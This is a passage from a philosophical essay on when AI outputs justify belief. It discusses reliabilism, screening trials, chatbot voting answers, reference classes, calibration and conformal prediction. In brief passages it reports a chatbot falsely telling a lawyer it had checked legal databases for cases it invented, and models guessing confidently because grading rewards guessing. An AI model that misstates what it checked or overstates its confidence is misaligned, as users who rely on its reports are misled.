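A reliabilist may not be able to say this. If the network did sort new people correctly 95% of the time, it would be reliable by Durán's own definition, however little science lay behind it. He could answer that the missing science is evidence about reliability, because a network with no connection to the known causes of crime has probably picked up something peculiar to its photographs and will fail on other people. Or he could require a link to science besides accuracy, but then his view is no longer quite reliabilism. He seems to want both. The first answer is easier to defend. The pneumonia classifier that relied on a metal marker also scored well, but any doctor who knew how it worked could have predicted that it would fail at a third hospital.

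Outside scrutiny can reveal problems that a test score can't. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but doctors would assume that it compared patients who got the same care, when in fact care had varied with the patient's history. A doctor who sent asthmatic patients home because of their low scores could have done a lot of harm.

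### Drugs and mammograms

Babic and colleagues' comparison with paracetamol resembles an earlier one by the philosopher Alex London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and that they have given lithium to stabilise mood for decades without a settled account of why it helps. Where medicine's knowledge of causes is this incomplete, he argues, it makes more sense to demand proof that an AI system is accurate than an explanation of how it works.

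The comparison is good, but a lithium tablet contains the same substance every year, whereas a software supplier may change the product between the trial and the clinic. An AI output also affects patients mostly through the person who reads it, who may ignore it or trust it too much. Testing the software alone therefore can't show whether doctors make better decisions with it. Grote and colleagues say that testing this ideally requires randomised trials, although such trials raise methodological problems that drug trials don't.

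Swedish researchers have run a trial of this kind on breast cancer screening, with about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues reported the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. For half of the women, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. For the other half, software first scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

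This trial is about as good as evidence of general reliability gets. It assigned women at random to each kind of reading, so differences between the women are unlikely to explain the result. It also measured how radiologists performed with the software, which is what a hospital would be paying for.

This evidence would justify adopting the system in a screening programme with similar patients and staff. The programme makes one decision for many women, so it needs to know how many more cancers AI would find on average, but not which women have them. If 8 in every 1,000 women screened have a cancer, a programme that screens 100,000 women would find about 644 of the 800 cancers with AI and about 590 without it.

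An individual woman with a clear result can infer much less from the trial. On the same figures, the AI-assisted programme misses 156 cancers, so between one and two in every 1,000 women with a clear result have cancer. She has an excellent reason to believe that she is well, but mostly because the disease is rare. Her chance of being free of cancer was already 99.2% before the scan. A program that cleared every woman without looking at her scan would be right 99.2% of the time but would find no cancers. For rare conditions, the share of correct outputs is therefore of little use on its own, and counting missed cancers and false alarms separately is better. Even from those counts, she can't learn whether her own scan is of a kind in which the radiologists and the software tend to miss cancer.

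### Who needs to have the reasons

The four-step argument doesn't require the user to have heard of any trial. BonJour meant his clairvoyant, Norman, to show that this is a mistake, and in 1990 Keith Lehrer gave an example involving a machine. A surgeon has secretly implanted a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is, but he has no idea why he thinks so. Lehrer held that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, even though the device is highly reliable.

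Goldman later replied that people judge such cases by mental lists of good and bad processes. Clairvoyance resembles processes on most people's bad list, so they call Norman's belief unjustified even when they are told that he is always right. This may well explain the reaction. But on some versions of the idea, whether a belief is justified depends on whose list we use. A hospital that has used a dosing system happily for years and a judge who has only read about AI-invented court cases could then disagree about whether the same belief is justified, and both be right.

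Jack Lyons replied that a belief a person doesn't infer from anything is justified only if it comes from a system like sight, which develops through learning and inborn constraints. Norman's power and Truetemp's device presumably didn't develop that way. The pharmacist uses sight to read "1,000 mg" on the screen, but sight doesn't establish that the limit is 1,000 mg, so on Lyons's account she needs separate support for that conclusion.

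Unlike Truetemp, most AI users know that a machine produced the answer, and they can ask how reliable it is. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out that Durán and Formanek's original theory required people to give reasons for thinking a process reliable. They want to keep that requirement because they see the theory as a guide for people who have to decide what to trust. A system's actual reliability can't guide anyone who has no evidence of it.

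They also argue that the process includes the user. They give the example of a rescue robot from a German research project called KIARA, which police might send into a suspected bomb laboratory. If the robot's display labels something "door, 100%", a novice may take this as beyond doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another. The robot's radiation map is designed for radiation from solid objects, and an officer who doesn't know this could take a clean map to mean that the room is safe.

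The officer can't examine the work of the hundreds of developers who may have contributed to the robot. Schmidt and Blatt therefore propose that certifiers, institutions that test systems against recognised standards, should examine the robot, its users' training and how the robot and its users work together. For this, certifiers need a list of the main design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what the developers have done about them. The officer then needs only to know that a trustworthy certifier has approved the robot for this job.

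Certification is probably the best way to make a system's general reliability accessible to users. Users must then decide whether to trust the certifier, but that question is easier because one institution can answer for many systems and outsiders can monitor it. Schmidt and Blatt say that trust in certifiers is reasonable mainly where people are free to expose misconduct. The officer can't tell from certification whether today's map is right, but certification can come with training in when to doubt the map.

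### Rare but serious errors

A success rate counts all errors alike. In a 2020 talk, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys argued that a single bad enough error can be a reason to stop regarding a system as reliable, even when the rate hardly changes. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket. Its engineers reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch, the software failed to convert a 64-bit number for the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit one because the number was too large. The rocket went off course and destroyed itself.

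A single error can matter a great deal because it may reveal how a system works. A well-known image classifier that was meant to tell huskies from wolves labelled a husky as a wolf because there was snow behind it. Someone who knows this can expect similar errors with other photographs of huskies in snow.

Durán takes the challenge seriously but thinks that users can often keep trusting a system after a terrible error. A random glitch is bad luck and leaves the system as reliable as before. He suggests running the system again under similar conditions, since an error that comes back is almost certainly systematic. For systematic errors, he looks for the fault in the evidence of reliability. A face recogniser tested on bare faces may fail on masked ones, so users should suspend their trust while people are wearing masks. If the evidence was of the wrong kind, as with the network that judged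 criminality from faces, users should give up their trust when better evidence is available. Sometimes nobody has thought of the problem, as when a program called NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient named Kathryn as a drug shopper because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. For such cases, Durán relies on doctors and researchers to debate and cross-check the outputs.

The rerun test doesn't suit AI very well. An image classifier normally gives the same output for the same image, so even a mistake confined to one unusual image would recur and look systematic. A chatbot that chooses its words partly at random can have a permanent flaw that shows up in only one run in fifty, and a second run probably wouldn't reveal it.

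A larger problem is that Durán's repairs mostly start after somebody has noticed an error. They help a hospital decide whether to keep using NarxCare, but a doctor seeing Kathryn's score for the first time knew of no error and needed a reason to open her records. Durán accepts that cross-checking every output would defeat the purpose of having the program, so he sensibly recommends it for critical outputs, such as one that labels a patient a drug shopper. Even a leading defender of general reliability therefore wants a case-specific ground as well when an error would be serious.

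His claim that Humphreys expects too much is better supported. Every source occasionally makes a dreadful mistake, including the experts people would consult instead.

### Believing an output and acting on it

Schmidt and Blatt think the seriousness of a possible error affects both what a user should believe and what they should do. In a standard example they use, someone who wants to make a deposit sees a long queue at the bank on a Friday and goes home, remembering that the bank is open on Saturdays. If little depends on the deposit, most people would say that the person knows the bank will be open. If missing the deposit would be a disaster, they would want the person to check first. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that a process has to be right more often to count as reliable when more is at stake. Other philosophers reply that the stakes only change whether it is wise to act on a belief.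 On either view, the pharmacist should check more carefully when a mistake could kill someone.

Durán and Jongsma separate the question of whether to believe an output from the question of what to do about it. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses, and hold that staff are justified in believing its results if it is reliable. But a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. If a reliable system detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, doctors who accept the output and are trying to be safe will still act differently. Some will give antibiotics at once, and others will wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

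Smart, James and colleagues (2020) take a similar view in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, and are less hostile to reliabilism than their title suggests. They compare a well-trained image classifier with an expert birdwatcher who recognises a pink-spotted flycatcher but can't say exactly how. If the expert is justified, so is someone who believes the classifier. But they argue that reliability can't justify using an output to make a decision that seriously affects someone's life. Their main example is COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely prisoners are to reoffend. A prisoner must be able to challenge such a decision, and someone must answer for it, so they want human procedures around the machine that make both possible.

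But a prisoner who challenges a score needs something to argue against. A statement that the tool is usually right gives them very little, whereas a list of the facts behind the score might include an old conviction that belongs to somebody else. So the right to challenge a decision is a reason to give case-specific grounds after all, mainly for fairness. Giving them should also make decisions more accurate, since prisoners often know things about themselves that aren't in the tool's data.

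Durán and Jongsma add in *Response to our reviewers* (2021) that doctors should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the data that went into it were good. They don't expect doctors to become programmers, but this is still quite a lot to ask of a doctor whose belief is supposedly justified already.

### Chatbots and the usual ways of judging a source

A dosing tool or a mammography program has a fairly definite job, so people can measure how well it does. Magnus objects that a chatbot has no stable rate of true answers, which would undermine the four-step argument's claim that the system is reliable. People who can't use a success rate can judge an unfamiliar source in other ways, but Magnus examines five and finds that none works well on chatbots.

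Readers can judge a claim by asking whether its source is an authority. Magnus says a chatbot can't be one, because it has a model of how people talk and no independent model of the world. Readers can also consider the style. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, but a chatbot can produce the style without the knowledge. A third test is whether the claim is plausible. This helps readers reject absurd answers but not accept sensible-looking ones, because a chatbot may present a guess in the same tone as a fact.

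People also test a source on things they already know and, if it does well, trust it a little further. Magnus tried asking ChatGPT about the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", a label that only a handful of papers use. When he asked about it directly, ChatGPT replied that it had no information. When he first asked about inductive risk, a related and much-discussed topic, it could answer that question well and then produce several paragraphs of often terrible material about the thesis. The good answer would have encouraged a reader who knew about inductive risk to trust the material that followed. The last method is to consult several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots adds little, and that someone who will consult traditional sources anyway may not need the chatbot.

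Magnus was writing about the chatbots of 2023, and some of what he says is out of date. He mentions two lawyers whom a judge fined for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The chatbot had told one of them that it found the cases in legal databases, which it could not consult. Many current chatbots can search the web and open documents, so when they say they have checked something, it may be true, and the user can often follow a link to see. Chatbots are also no longer limited to words, since the models tested on *Humanity's First Exam* had to answer questions about photographs, such as the one of the steaming mugs. That exam also shows that a percentage can make sense for a named model on a fixed set of questions, although scores dropped when models had to answer every variant correctly, which supports Magnus's point about wording.

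His argument about style doesn't depend on when he made it and, if anything, matters more now, because readers get fewer warnings from a chatbot that seldom says anything absurd. His argument about authority is weaker, since a printed dose table is an authority even though it has no model of the world either.

### When nobody remembers the reasons

If AI systems become reliable over a wide range of questions, Magnus's objection will lose much of its force, but Hila's worry will grow, because it is about what happens when the answers are good. Hila argues that language models pass on claims whose grounds people have already worked out, and that a steady supply of correct answers gives people less reason to learn those grounds or to work out new ones. A pharmacist who forgets why patients with weak kidneys need less metformin can ask a colleague, but not if the whole profession has forgotten.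 Hila wants to prevent this with guidelines for individual users, standards within institutions and, if necessary, laws.

Hila bases this prediction on a theory of knowledge, not on measurements of people losing their understanding. But reliabilists have their own reason to take it seriously, because several of Durán's indicators depend on experts who can choose good data, spot a strange result and argue about what it means. If people stop acquiring that expertise because the system is usually right, they will gradually lose the ability to tell whether it is still usually right.

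The danger is smaller where mistakes eventually come to light. A missed breast cancer is often discovered later, even if no one can still read mammograms well, so a screening programme could keep counting its failures. In fields where expert judgement is the only test of an answer, such as the interpretation of legal doctrine, a community that no longer understood the reasons behind the answers might not notice that the answers had got worse.

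## From an average to a single case

Suppose the supplier's 95% comes from a test in which the system correctly answered 9,500 of 10,000 questions about kidney dosing. Of the 10,000 questions, 9,000 were about drugs that hospitals use every day, and the system got 8,820 of them right, or 98%. The other 1,000 were about rarely used drugs, and it got 680 right, or 68%. The pharmacist is now asking about a rarely used antiviral for a patient on dialysis. Only 20 test questions involved both a rarely used drug and dialysis, and the system got 11 of those right, or 55%.

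The 95% is the wrong figure for this question, though it would help a hospital decide whether to buy the system. It is an average in which common drugs outnumber rare ones nine to one, and she knows her drug is rare. If the system were right 95% of the time on questions like hers, it would score 11 or less out of 20 about once in five million tests.

Choosing between 68% and 55% is harder. The 55% comes from the questions most like hers, but there were only 20. The 95% confidence interval (a range from a method that captures the true rate 95% of the time) runs from about 34% to 74%, which includes 68%. A system with a true rate of 68% would score 55% or lower on 20 such questions about one time in six.

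Statisticians often blend such figures. She could treat the rare-drug average as if it were another 20 questions like hers, which gives (11 + 0.68 × 20) ÷ 40, or about 62%. The right weight for the average depends on how much the system's success rate varies between small groups of rare-drug questions, which someone with the full test results could estimate. She doesn't need that estimate, because she should look up the dose whether the figure is 55%, 62% or 68%. The choice would matter more if one figure were high enough for her to act on and another were not.

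### The reference class problem

A reference class is the group of cases whose success rate someone uses to judge one case. Any case belongs to many groups, and the reference class problem is how to choose between them. Taking the smallest group doesn't always solve the problem, because two groups can overlap without either containing the other. Suppose 400 of the test questions were about dialysis patients, and the system got 352 of them right, or 88%. The pharmacist's question is both a rare-drug question, a kind the system got right 68% of the time, and a dialysis question, a kind it got right 88% of the time. If the test included no questions that were both, the pharmacist couldn't tell from the counts alone which rate to use.

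In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended judging a single case by the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Wesley Salmon later added that the class should be homogeneous, so that people divide it only by features that make a difference to the result. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, explains why these demands conflict in ordinary statistics. Each extra feature makes the class narrower but leaves fewer cases, and a model with many features and few cases may memorise the cases.

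He illustrates the problem with Charles Shonubi, whom US officials caught at New York's JFK airport in December 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. Shonubi had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount. The first estimate multiplied 427.7 grams by eight, giving about 3.4 kg, but the resulting judgment was overturned for lack of "specific evidence". The next estimate was based on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at JFK between his first and last trips. It isn't obvious why the comparison should have been limited to Nigerians, or to people at that airport, rather than covering smugglers in general. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and the average for toll collectors would have been very different.

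Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can sometimes avoid the conflict because they can use a huge number of features of each case and still predict new cases well. He compares this to having a very narrow class with reliable statistics. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, disagree. Equally accurate networks often make different predictions about the same person, which would be hard to explain if each network used the right class for that person. Their objection seems correct. Using thousands of features still involves a choice about which past cases count as similar, and that choice is harder to see than it was in Shonubi's case.

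### Which process produced the belief

Reliabilists face a version of the same problem, because the process that produces a belief can be described in many ways. The pharmacist's could be described as trusting a screen, trusting this AI system, or trusting this AI system about a rare drug for a dialysis patient, and each description has its own success rate. The philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed this generality problem in 1998, arguing that reliabilists need a principled way to choose one description.

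Some reliabilists define the process by what happens in the believer's head. The process is then the same for metformin and for the rare antiviral, since the pharmacist reads the answer and accepts it both times. Her belief about the antiviral is therefore assigned the 95%, the figure she has most reason to reject. In 2004 James Beebe proposed dividing processes by every factor that affects the success rate. That avoids the 95%, but the dividing has no stopping point. Some odd combination of age, weight and wording will pick out exactly the 11 questions that the system got right. The system is 100% reliable in that group, so by the same method every true belief would end up justified and every false one unjustified.

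Another solution is to define the process broadly but measure its reliability over a restricted range of cases. These cases would have similar inputs, and the system would have given, or should have given, a similar answer in each. There must also be a reason the system does well in that range, such as training on cases of that sort. Some restriction is necessary because almost no AI system is reliable over every possible input. When Michael Alcorn and colleagues rotated pictures of vehicles in 2019, a vision model misclassified 97% of the poses, and it labeled a motor scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute. A user could still be justified in trusting the model to identify an upright scooter. Restricting the range can also reveal a failure. One system that guessed people's gender from photographs was right about 99% of the time for white men and 65% of the time for the group it did worst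 on. A user would be justified in trusting its guesses about white men, but not its guesses about the other group.

This proposal avoids Beebe's problem because it sets the range by similarity rather than by success. Someone who "multiplies" by adding will get two times two right, but the range also has to include two times three, which they will get wrong.

The proposal sensibly implies that the pharmacist can be justified in believing the system about an everyday drug, and that the system's success with everyday drugs doesn't support her belief about the antiviral. But it doesn't determine which of 68%, 88% and 55% applies to her question. Some test questions involve a similar drug and others a similar patient, and someone has to judge which similarity matters more. A pharmacologist could make a good start by, for instance, finding out whether dialysis removes this drug from the blood.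 However, that is knowledge about the case, and it would also help to find the dose without the system.

The proposal is therefore better as a theory of what makes beliefs justified than as advice. A theory can leave the edges of the range vague, and an externalist can accept that the pharmacist never learns the rate inside it, but the pharmacist herself wants to know that rate.

### Chatbots on how to vote

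Questions about voting are a real case in which the average depends heavily on the user's language. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports a June 2026 test of models from six companies on questions about ten US states, asked in English and Spanish. Each state had 15 ordinary questions, such as whether a voter can vote by mail, and five built on misleading claims. On the ordinary questions, 71% of the English answers were accurate, clear and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones.

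| Ordinary questions | Accurate, clear and complete |
|---|---|
| All six models, English | 71% |
| All six models, Spanish | 55% |
| GPT-5.5, English | 89% |
| GPT-5.5, Spanish | 82% |
| Muse Spark, English | 61% |
| Muse Spark, Spanish | 38% |

The rate also depends on what counts as "correct". More than half of the English answers that fell short were accurate but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. About 12% of all the English answers were outdated or inaccurate, so someone who only wants to avoid false statements can expect a rate above 71%.

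Accuracy on a narrower question can be much lower than any of these averages. Arizona voters whose ballot signature officials can't verify have a few days to fix the problem. Seven of 12 answers about this process were outdated or inaccurate. Most of the models gave the deadline as five business days after Election Day, but for 2026 it was five calendar days. A voter who relied on the wrong rule could have turned up two days late. The success rate also changed with the wording of the question. Utah asks for four identification digits on postal ballots, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the question was about the digits, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the alternative.

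The figures for small groups are rough. Each model answered a given question once in each language, so a model's score for one state in one language is based on only 15 answers, and one answer changes it by almost seven percentage points. De la Fuente and colleagues also chose states with recent changes or disputes, where errors are more likely.

The study found one useful class of answers that voters can recognise, those that cited no source. Only a third of these were complete, and fewer than one in ten of the Spanish ones were. Anyone can see whether an answer has links, whereas few voters would know that their state had recently changed its rule on signatures. Missing links are still only statistical evidence about an answer, but they are a good reason to check it.

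The generality problem arises here because the process the researchers tested may not be the one that produced a voter's answer. For five of the six companies, they used a developer interface, which may lack the instructions and election safeguards in the app that voters use. They tested Meta's model by hand in its chatbot, so its score isn't strictly comparable with the others. Products can also change partway through a test. According to States United's *AI and Elections*, Google's AI search began replacing its written summaries with lists of links around 2 February 2026, apparently more often for election questions than for others. An accuracy rate for the summaries would be of little use to someone who now gets only links.

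### Statistics and verdicts about one person

Some philosophers think that even after we find the right figure, it can fail to justify a belief about one person, however high it is. Their standard example comes from L. Jonathan Cohen, who in 1977 imagined a rodeo where only 499 of the 1,000 spectators had paid. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of a ticket, with no evidence about him except that he was there. There is a 50.1% chance that he didn't pay, and civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely than not, but hardly anyone thinks he should lose. Many would still object to a ruling against him if only 10 people had paid, which would raise the chance to 99%.

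One explanation is that Alfred belongs to other reference classes. Roth and Tolbert discuss a version by Renée Jorgensen Bolinger in which 10 of the 1,000 spectators paid, and Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout there. Nine of the ten former scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. The chance that he sneaked in is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on the class. With these numbers he must have paid, although no single percentage shows this. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so someone was counted twice, and only Alfred is in both groups.

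But the original case is troubling even with a single class, and Martin Smith's theory of normic support is meant to explain why. In Smith's view, evidence justifies a claim only if it would be abnormal for the evidence to be true and the claim false. "Abnormal" here means needing a special explanation, not just being rare. If a witness says she saw Alfred climb the fence and he didn't, there must be an explanation, such as that she lied or mistook someone else for him. If Alfred is one of the spectators who paid, nothing needs explaining, because everyone knew there were some. Similarly, it would be unlikely but not abnormal for the lottery ticket from the discussion of safe belief to win.

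On this theory, the supplier's test score can't justify the pharmacist in believing a dose outright. Given the score, she expects some wrong answers, so one more would need no special explanation. The regulator's table can justify outright belief, because a wrong number there would mean a misprint or a failure of review. A pocket calculator can too, so the theory doesn't rule out relying on machines in general.

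Awkwardly, Smith's theory can favour believing the less reliable source. Suppose the table has a misprint in one row out of 200, and some future AI system gives a wrong dose once in 10,000 questions, with no pattern to the errors. The theory favours believing the table, but patients would be safer if the pharmacist followed the AI. A defender can reasonably reply that she should act on the AI's answer without fully believing it. But the theory then offers little guidance at a pharmacy counter, where the dose matters more than what she believes.

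Case-specific grounds matter more when an output accuses someone. Suing Alfred is wrong partly because he would pay for what other people did, an objection that doesn't apply to a question about metformin. Roth and Tolbert give a real example from the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman at the club handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were Black and few members were, so his race was some statistical evidence that he was an attendant. But every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin didn't, and she ignored that better evidence.

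### Predictions for judges

*On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* (Bex and Prakken, 2021) applies this lesson to software that predicts court decisions. One system correctly predicted 70% of US Supreme Court decisions from facts such as the date and which lower court had heard the case. Others predict European Court of Human Rights rulings from the wording of documents, with roughly 75% to 80% accuracy. A judge might take a prediction as a sign of what most colleagues would do, and depart from it only for a special reason.

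Bex and Prakken think this is a mistake. They compare the judge to someone drawing a ball from an urn that is 80% red and 20% blue. With no other information, red is the sensible guess. But if you know that the blue balls were put in last and the urn wasn't shaken, it would be irrational to still give the top ball an 80% chance of being red. (They suggest 20%, but on their own description it should be close to zero.) A judge has read the file, so always knows more about the case than the software's prediction. The software may be right in all the clear cases and often wrong in the hard ones, and the judge can only tell whether a case is clear or hard by thinking about it. They conclude that a predictor helps only if it gives legal reasons, and that the judge should weigh those reasons and ignore the success rate.

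Bex and Prakken's argument is strongest where it depends on the role of judges. The software predicts what a court will do, which may not be what the law requires, so its prediction can be accurate even when the decision is bad. This problem doesn't arise with a dose, and Bex and Prakken accept that an accurate skin-cancer detector can outperform a doctor at the doctor's own task.

The advice to set the statistics aside and think about the particular case is weaker outside the courtroom. It assumes that people use the extra information well. Since Paul Meehl's 1954 book on the subject, psychologists have repeatedly found that simple formulas predict outcomes such as patients' recovery about as well as experts who know each case, and often better. Extra facts are a reason to doubt the average, but an expert who overrules a good average on a hunch often makes the prediction worse.

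### Confidence scores

A confidence score seems to offer a figure for the particular output, and so a way round these problems. The usual requirement is that the score be calibrated:

P(output is correct | stated confidence = p) = p, for every value of p that the system uses.

The vertical line in the formula means "given that". The formula describes the group of all outputs with the same score, and nothing follows from it about any single output except that it belongs to that group. A calibrated 90% is therefore still a success rate, for a reference class that the system has chosen.

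If the dosing system marked every answer "95%", it would be perfectly calibrated on the 10,000 questions but useless for telling good answers from bad. If it marked answers about common drugs 98% and rare ones 68%, it would still be perfectly calibrated, and users could see which answers were more likely to be wrong. The Brier score measures this difference by averaging (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The score is 0.0475 when every answer is marked 95% and 0.0394 when the system uses the two levels.

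A calibrated score can also systematically mislead one kind of user. Suppose the system marks 1,000 answers "90%" and 900 of them are right. Of the 800 answers about common drugs, 768 (96%) are right. Of the 200 about rare drugs, only 132 (66%) are right. A pharmacist who mostly handles rare drugs and relies on the score would regularly be overconfident in the system's answers.

Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, addresses this. In the version that Roth and Tolbert use, someone lists the reference classes that matter, and in every class S on the list, the average score must match the actual success rate to within a small margin ε:

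| average confidence in S − share correct in S | ≤ ε

The list can include classes that depend on the score itself, such as "rare-drug answers marked 90%". The method finds a class where the scores are too high or too low on average, shifts them, and repeats. Each shift lowers the Brier score by roughly the size of the class (as a share of all cases) times the square of the error. If every answer starts at 95%, lowering the rare-drug scores by 27 points reduces the Brier score by 0.1 × 0.27², or about 0.0073, and raising the others by three points reduces it by another 0.0008. Since the Brier score can't fall below zero, the corrections must eventually stop.

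The improvement stops when a class is too small. The pharmacist's group is 0.2% of the test, and its 20 answers are too few to show whether its score should be 68% or 55%. Multicalibration can protect her only as a member of classes that someone has listed and that contain enough cases.

### When two models disagree

Roth and Tolbert accept that no amount of statistics will settle the right probability for one person, but they show that the problem doesn't accumulate when a model makes predictions about thousands of people. The concern is that a hospital could have two models for predicting which patients will be readmitted within 12 weeks. Both could be consistent with every class of patients the hospital has checked, but disagree about a large share of individual patients. If the hospital sends nurses to visit the patients most at risk, choosing a model would mean choosing arbitrarily who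 gets a visit.

The hospital can use the disagreement to correct the models. It can look at all the patients to whom model A gives a clearly higher risk than model B does, and count how many came back. Suppose A's average for these patients is 40% and B's is 20%. If 25% came back, A was 15 points too high and B was 5 points too low. Whatever the count, at least one model must be off by half the gap or more, so these patients are a reference class on which that model is wrong. Correcting the model for this class lowers its Brier score, and the hospital can then look for further disagreements. This process has to stop, and when it does, the two models almost agree about almost every patient.

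Roth and Tolbert estimate that models starting with a Brier score of 0.1 or less would need about 800 rounds and 34,000 patient records to come within 5 points of each other for 95% of patients, with 95% assurance. The estimate leaves out constant factors, so a hospital might need several times as many records, but a large health system could still manage that.

This is a good answer to the worry that large-scale prediction is arbitrary, but it is less help to a single patient, who may be among the 5% for whom the models still differ. Even when the models agree, both may be wrong about the patient's risk because they lack the same important fact. The pharmacist's dialysis questions are 0.2% of the total, so they could all fall within the permitted exceptions.

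### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers, rather than one answer with a probability, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. To build the sets, someone records how highly the system rated the correct answers to a few hundred questions, then finds the cut-off that about 90% of those answers passed. The set for a new question contains every candidate answer that passes the cut-off. For a question about a dose, the set might contain only 1,000 mg if the question is easy, or four possible doses if it is hard.

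For an error rate α, which here is 10%, the guarantee is:

P(the correct answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds no matter how bad the underlying system is, because a bad system produces larger sets. The main condition is that the new question and the earlier ones are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order doesn't matter. A change in the kinds of patients or in the software would violate this condition.

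The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over all questions. If there are nine questions about common drugs for every one about a rare drug, sets that contain the right dose 93% of the time for common drugs and 63% of the time for rare ones would meet a 90% guarantee exactly. The supplier can correct this by finding a separate cut-off for each group, but small groups again limit what the method can guarantee. With 20 earlier questions from a group, it can't guarantee more than 20 out of 21, or about 95%, without including every possible answer in the set.

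The pharmacist would like a 90% guarantee for this exact patient. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can offer this without assumptions about how the data behave. Suppose that patients' measurements vary continuously, so that no two are exactly alike, and that the method must work for every possible relationship between measurements and doses. Then for almost any new patient, the range of doses it gives must be infinitely wide at least 90% of the time. A method could meet the guarantee without using the patient's measurements at all, by allowing every dose nine times in ten and no dose the tenth time, and the theorem means that no method can do much better.

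The method has no data on this exact patient, and without assumptions, results from similar patients needn't be informative about this one. To get a useful range, we have to assume that patients with nearly the same kidney function need nearly the same dose. That is very plausible for most drugs, but it comes from pharmacology, not from the guarantee. It is also the kind of judgement about similarity that the reference class problem began with.

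### How well language models know when they are right

A developer can get a confidence figure from a language model by reading off the probability it assigned to its answer, by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answer recurs, or by asking the model how sure it is. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2022 that large models' probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was also well calibrated at first, but that the further training that turned it into a chatbot made its calibration much worse.

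A model's stated confidence can be very poorly calibrated on hard questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions released in January 2025, asked models to state their confidence with each answer. The leading models of the time got fewer than one in ten right and had calibration errors of more than 70 percentage points. That figure exaggerates their overconfidence, because the exam included only questions that earlier models had failed. Even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident if it were judged mainly on its wrong answers. Still, a model that could recognise unusually difficult questions would have lowered its confidence on them, and these models mostly didn't.

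In September 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech attributed much of the problem to the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know. They suggested announcing a threshold t and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model gains on average only by answering when it is more than 90% likely to be right. The same year, Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT applied a related idea to training, rewarding models for correct answers but subtracting a penalty, based on the Brier score, for misplaced confidence. This substantially improved calibration without reducing accuracy, even on kinds of questions outside the training set, where training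 on correctness alone made calibration worse.

So poor calibration is avoidable in language models, but it was still causing problems in 2026. De la Fuente and colleagues found that the models often answered definitely when a voting rule was conditional or had recently changed, without mentioning that it might not apply. Most users can judge a model's confidence only from its wording. In experiments that Mark Steyvers and colleagues published in 2025, people overestimated how often a model's answers were right when it explained them in its usual style. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

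## Explanations of how an output was produced

Confidence scores and prediction sets are ways to judge an answer by comparing it with others. A supplier could instead tell the user how the system reached its answer. Many people mean this when they ask for "explainable AI", and European law sometimes requires it.

### How the main methods work

A made-up score, small enough to work out by hand, is enough to show what the methods do. Suppose a hospital rates patients' risk of falling by multiplying x, the number of sedating drugs a patient takes, by y, the number of falls the patient had last year:

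f(x, y) = x × y

Nurses keep a closer watch on anyone who scores 10 or more. Ann takes two sedating drugs and fell five times, and Ben takes five and fell twice, so both score 10. Neither the patients nor the nurses have seen the formula.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains an output with a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the real one for cases close to the one in question. For Ann, it would work roughly like this:

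1. Make up patients who differ slightly from Ann, with one to three drugs and four to six falls.
2. Run each of them through the scoring system and record the score.
3. Give more weight to the made-up patients who are most like Ann.
4. Find the straight-line formula that best fits the recorded scores.
5. Present the weights in that formula as the explanation.

Ann's formula is 5x + 2y − 10, so each drug has a weight of 5 and each fall a weight of 2. Ben's is 2x + 5y − 10, with the weights reversed. Each formula describes the model well near its own patient. Ann's correctly predicts that a third drug would raise her score from 10 to 15, but it would wrongly give Ben a score of 19.

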